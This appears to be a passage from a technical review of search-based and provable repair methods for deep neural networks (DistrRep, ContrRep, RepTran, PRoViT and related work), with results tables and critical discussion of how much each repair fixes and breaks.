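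Other researchers have tried to predict a repair's outcome before engineers spend time on it. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues used measures of a network's confidence to predict which pictures Arachne would break and which it would fix. Their predictions had an average accuracy of 88% for breaks and 72% for fixes, on balanced samples where guessing would be right about half the time. In a follow-up with four repair methods and ten datasets, *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2025) selected a method that met the developers' needs in 16 of 24 cases.

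## Can the approach handle ranked risks, control systems and Transformers?

NeuRecover can target one type of mistake, but it cannot weigh several types by risk. It also needs a correct label for every input, and its experiments covered only convolutional image classifiers. Ishikawa and his colleagues have since developed three methods for other cases. DistrRep repairs several types of mistake according to risk, ContrRep repairs networks that control machines, and RepTran repairs Transformers, the design behind most current language models. Like Arachne, all three search for new values for a few suspicious weights, and none uses the training history.

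### Ranking mistakes by risk

A working group of engineers from carmakers and other companies drew up a prototype benchmark that ranks a driving network's mistakes by danger. According to the National Institute of Informatics, the benchmark sorts 12 types of misperception into three risk levels and combines them into one score.

*Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) introduced DistrRep to improve a network's risk-weighted score. DistrRep first groups the network's mistakes by type, such as people classified as riders or trains classified as buses. For each type, it locates suspicious weights and searches for better values, much as Arachne does, to produce a separate repaired network. These repairs may set the same weight to different values, and a fix for one type may undo another. DistrRep therefore runs a further search to merge the repairs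 into a single network, judging each candidate by the risk-weighted score.

The team tested three networks on images of single objects cropped from an existing dataset of driving scenes. Ishikawa and Arcaini (2023), in *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep*, report the results for one of them, EfficientNetB7. They compare DistrRep with two versions of Arachne and four versions of retraining, some of which took the risk levels into account. The table shows average changes, and a higher risk-weighted score is better.

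| Method | Change in risk-weighted score | Change in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on new data | +0.33 | +0.13 |
| Further training on new data, weighted by risk | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Retraining on new and original data | +0.87 | +0.22 |
| Retraining on new and original data, weighted by risk | −0.18 | −0.35 |
| Arachne | −1.09 | −11.77 |
| Arachne, aiming at the risk-weighted score | +1.44 | −18.30 |
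| DistrRep | +7.57 | −5.80 |

DistrRep raised the score much more than the other six methods did. Its lowest result was 6.79, while the highest for any other method was 2.94. Ishikawa and Arcaini write that only DistrRep improved the score, but four of the other methods also raised it on average.

Weighting by risk alone made retraining slightly worse, and Arachne improved little when it optimized the same score as DistrRep. This suggests that DistrRep did better because it repairs each type of mistake separately, although its extra searches may also have helped.

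The repair led to a net increase of roughly five or six mistakes per 100 pictures. That could be worthwhile if the new mistakes are harmless and the old ones were dangerous, but a combined score can't show whether this is the case, because it can rise while one dangerous type of mistake becomes more common. Ishikawa sees the same weakness in average accuracy. Engineers would still have to check each of the 12 types of mistake.

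The DistrRep team, joined by Thomas Laurent, also published *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Because carmakers are reluctant to share driving data, *Federated Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets several companies repair a common network without exchanging raw data. In tests with three networks and 2 to 10 participants, the method worked as well as repair on the pooled data.

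### Repairing a controller without labels

A network that controls a machine often has no correct outputs to learn from. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the network receives the speed and position of its own car and of the car ahead, and returns an acceleration. Engineers can tell whether the car kept a safe distance, but not whether a single acceleration was correct.

ContrRep uses this second kind of judgement. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate the whole car and check its behaviour against a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. The requirement for cruise control is

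$$\square_{[0,50]}\left(d_{\text{rel}} \geq d_{\text{safe}} + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}} \;\wedge\; v_{\text{ego}} \leq 30\right)$$

The square means "always", here from time 0 to time 50. The distance to the car ahead, $d_{\text{rel}}$, must be at least a fixed safe distance plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, $v_{\text{ego}}$, and $v_{\text{ego}}$ must not exceed 30.

The logic also gives each simulated drive a robustness score, the smallest margin by which the car met the requirement. Suppose the fixed distance is 10 and the car travels at 20, so the required gap is 38. If the smallest actual gap during the drive is 41, the robustness is 3. If it is 36, the robustness is −2 and the test fails.

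ContrRep searches for new weight values with differential evolution, the method in the revised Arachne, and scores each candidate by the share of tests it passes. Each weight can move only between half and double its existing value. Testing each candidate takes many simulated drives, so Lyu and colleagues also built a faster version. It tries the failed tests in order, starting with those closest to passing, and when one still fails, it assumes the harder ones would fail too. It uses a similar shortcut for tests that originally passed. The faster version ran 43% to 84% fewer simulated drives, but its repairs were usually somewhat worse.

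The experiments covered two controllers for cruise control and two for a Toyota model of fuel control, all tiny networks with 450 to 1,800 weights. Each originally passed all 100 tests, so Lyu and colleagues damaged ten random weights until it passed fewer than 60. They then gave ContrRep the location of the damaged weights, sometimes adding two or four healthy ones to imitate imprecise fault localisation. They chose this design to keep localisation errors from affecting the results, so the experiments tested only the search, not whether a localisation method could have found the damaged weights.

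With the exact locations, ContrRep raised the share of tests passed from 20% to 80.6% on the first cruise controller and from 24% to 80.5% on the second. It broke almost no tests that had passed before the repair. Adding four healthy weights to the list improved the result on the first controller to 91.5%. The researchers attribute this to their settings, which gave the search more candidates when it had more weights to change.

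Fuel control was harder. One controller passed 35 tests before repair, and ContrRep broke 36% of them when the list included four healthy weights. The paper reports an overall pass rate of 59.6% for that case, but its repair and break rates imply about 46%. With two healthy weights, the figures are consistent but the results are almost as poor. ContrRep broke about 12 of the 35 tests, and the number of passing tests rose only to about 44.

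These regressions occur because the fitness function counts only the total number of tests passed, so fixing two tests and breaking one counts as progress. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that some users would not accept this, and they leave a version that protects passing tests to future work. They also measured success on the same 100 tests that guided the search, so the results do not show how the repaired controllers would behave in new situations.

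### Choosing weights in a Transformer

Yuta Ishimoto of the University of Osaka developed RepTran with Ishikawa and others to repair vision Transformers. A vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different patches, and a feed-forward network of two fully connected layers with a non-linear function between them. RepTran changes weights only in the feed-forward network of the last of 12 blocks. That network alone has about 4.7 million weights.

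Earlier research on Transformers suggested that the units between the two layers store much of what the model has learned. RepTran therefore begins by giving each of these 3,072 units a neuron score, the product of two measures:

$$\text{score}_i = \left|\sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{right}}_{ij}| - \sum_j |\Sigma^{\text{wrong}}_{ij}|\right| \times \bar{a}_i$$

Here $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between units $i$ and $j$, which measures how much their signals vary together. RepTran calculates it once for inputs the network gets right and once for the targeted mistakes. The first factor is therefore large when a unit's signal varies differently on the two groups. The second, $\bar{a}_i$, is the unit's average signal on the mistakes. RepTran scales both factors to between 0 and 1 before multiplying them, so a unit scores high only if both are high.

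Every weight in the feed-forward network connects to exactly one of these units. RepTran multiplies each weight's forward and backward impact by its unit's score, rescales the two results and averages them. In the main experiment, it selected the 472 weights with the highest averages, or 0.01% of the total.

Differential evolution then looks for new values that maximise

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}}\sum_{\text{right}} S + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{\text{wrong}} S$$

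where $S$ is 1 for an input that the candidate classifies correctly and $1/(1+L)$ for one that it gets wrong with loss $L$. As in the revised Arachne, $\alpha$ multiplies the credit for fixing mistakes, and at the default of 10 the formula strongly favours repair. If there are 19 targeted mistakes, fixing one can add up to 0.53, while breaking half of all the correct inputs subtracts at most 0.5.

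*RepTran* tested values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 and found no significant effect on the repair rate or the break rate, possibly because even at $\alpha = 1$, fixing one of 19 mistakes can outweigh breaking about 5% of the correct inputs. A more cautious repair would probably need values well below 1, which the experiment did not cover.

### What RepTran fixed and broke

The experiments used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. Before repair, the networks were 91.2% and 86.3% accurate, respectively. On each dataset, the researchers targeted three kinds of mistake: images of one class labelled as another specific class, images of other classes wrongly given a certain label, and images of a certain class given any other label. They took the three worst examples of each kind, giving 18 benchmarks across the two datasets, and ran each method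 five times.

RepTran repaired 74.7% of the targeted mistakes on average, compared with 17.1% for Arachne, but it broke 1.5% of the inputs the model had classified correctly, compared with 0.2%. Each benchmark's test set had only 8 to 42 targeted mistakes but more than 8,600 correct answers. For the most common confusion between two CIFAR-100 classes, RepTran fixed about 20 of 21 mistakes and broke about 82 correct answers, while Arachne fixed about 4 and broke about 18. Both methods thus broke roughly four or five correct answers for every targeted fix, close to the upper end of NeuRecover's range in its targeted tests.

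The worst case was a Tiny-ImageNet class that the network often failed to recognise. RepTran fixed about 12 of 13 targeted mistakes but broke about 490 correct predictions. The paper describes the trade-off as reasonable because the break rate never exceeded 5.7%, but a team that had to investigate 490 new failures to remove 12 old ones would be unlikely to agree. As with NeuRecover's targeted tests, these counts exclude any other mistakes that RepTran fixed.

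Much of RepTran's advantage over Arachne comes from changing more weights. Arachne's Pareto front contained 11 weights on average, compared with RepTran's 472. The researchers therefore built a variant, ArachneW, which ranks weights by the average of their forward and backward impact and can select any number of them. They compared it with RepTran at 11, 236, 472 and 944 weights on both datasets. RepTran had a significantly higher repair rate in only one of the eight comparisons, with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. Each comparison used nine benchmarks, so the tests could have missed modest differences. At 944 weights, however, ArachneW had a slightly better balance of repairs and breaks on both datasets. The neuron score seems to help mainly when a repair may change very few weights.

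The choice of weights still matters, since changing 472 random weights repaired only 8.3% of the targeted mistakes. However, RepTran and ArachneW usually chose different weights, with a median overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no weights in common) to 1 (identical sets). If two largely different sets of weights can correct the same mistakes about equally well, neither set is likely to be the single cause. Fault localisation may be finding weights with enough influence to correct a mistake, rather than the weights that produced it.

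### Fine-tuning and repair with guarantees

Some repair methods offer a guarantee instead of relying on a search. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PRoViT, which changes only the last layer of a vision Transformer. Each label's output depends linearly on that layer's weights, so the requirement that the correct label $l$ has the highest output can be written as a set of linear inequalities, $y_l > y_i$ for every other label $i$. A standard solver then looks for the smallest weight changes that satisfy the inequalities for every picture in the repair set. If it finds a solution, the network will classify all those pictures correctly, but the guarantee does not cover any others.

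PRoViT has two other variants. One fine-tunes the layer, continuing ordinary training on that layer alone until the network classifies every picture in the repair set correctly. The other fine-tunes briefly and then uses the solver. When Nawas and colleagues repaired one vision Transformer with 2,000 pictures distorted by simulated weather, its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 0.22 percentage points with any variant. The same methods lowered the accuracy of ResNet152, a convolutional network, by between 11 and 78 points. The researchers do not yet have an explanation for the difference.

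*RepTran* compares all three variants with its own method on the 18 benchmarks. It applies PRoViT to the feed-forward network that RepTran changes, although Nawas and colleagues designed PRoViT for the final layer. The table shows average differences relative to RepTran, so +10% means a repair rate one-tenth higher, not ten percentage points higher.

| PRoViT variant | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
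|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Fine-tuning, then solver | +5% | −20% | +51% |

The solver alone also ran out of time on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet benchmarks, which its averages leave out.

The paper emphasises that no variant beat RepTran on all three measures. But the combination of fine-tuning and solver fixed more and broke less than RepTran on average, and its only disadvantage was that it was slower. RepTran took about eight minutes per repair, so a run 50% longer would rarely matter to a team repairing a safety-critical system.

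The results for fine-tuning alone are even harder to reconcile with a need for search. Fine-tuning had a higher repair rate than RepTran in 15 of the 18 benchmarks and was faster in 17. Its average break rate was also higher, which the paper attributes to overfitting, or fitting the few repair pictures too closely. But that average depends heavily on two benchmarks where fine-tuning broke more than twice as many inputs as RepTran, and it broke fewer in 10 of the 18.

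The researchers also counted inputs that only one method broke and that it broke in all five runs. This count favours RepTran over the combined PRoViT variant, which had 525 such inputs across the benchmarks, compared with 137 for RepTran and 81 for ArachneW. This seems to conflict with PRoViT's lower average break rate, but RepTran's random search probably breaks different inputs in each run, so it breaks fewer of them in all five.

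### Language models

The experiments with RepTran covered only image classifiers. The method could in principle apply to large language models, because they also contain feed-forward networks. But the researchers say it is unclear whether changing only those networks would work at that scale or finish in a practical time.

Other groups have tried related ideas on text. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (*IRepair*, 2025) reduced toxic output from three small language models by repeatedly training only the block most sensitive to bad examples. They report that this repaired the models 43.6% more effectively, and disrupted general performance 46% less, than direct preference optimisation, a common training method that updates the whole model. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (*WARP*, 2026) used a solver to correct every chosen mistake in four text classifiers while keeping every answer on a protected list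 correct, but accuracy on other texts fell from 98% or 99% to between 84% and 93%.
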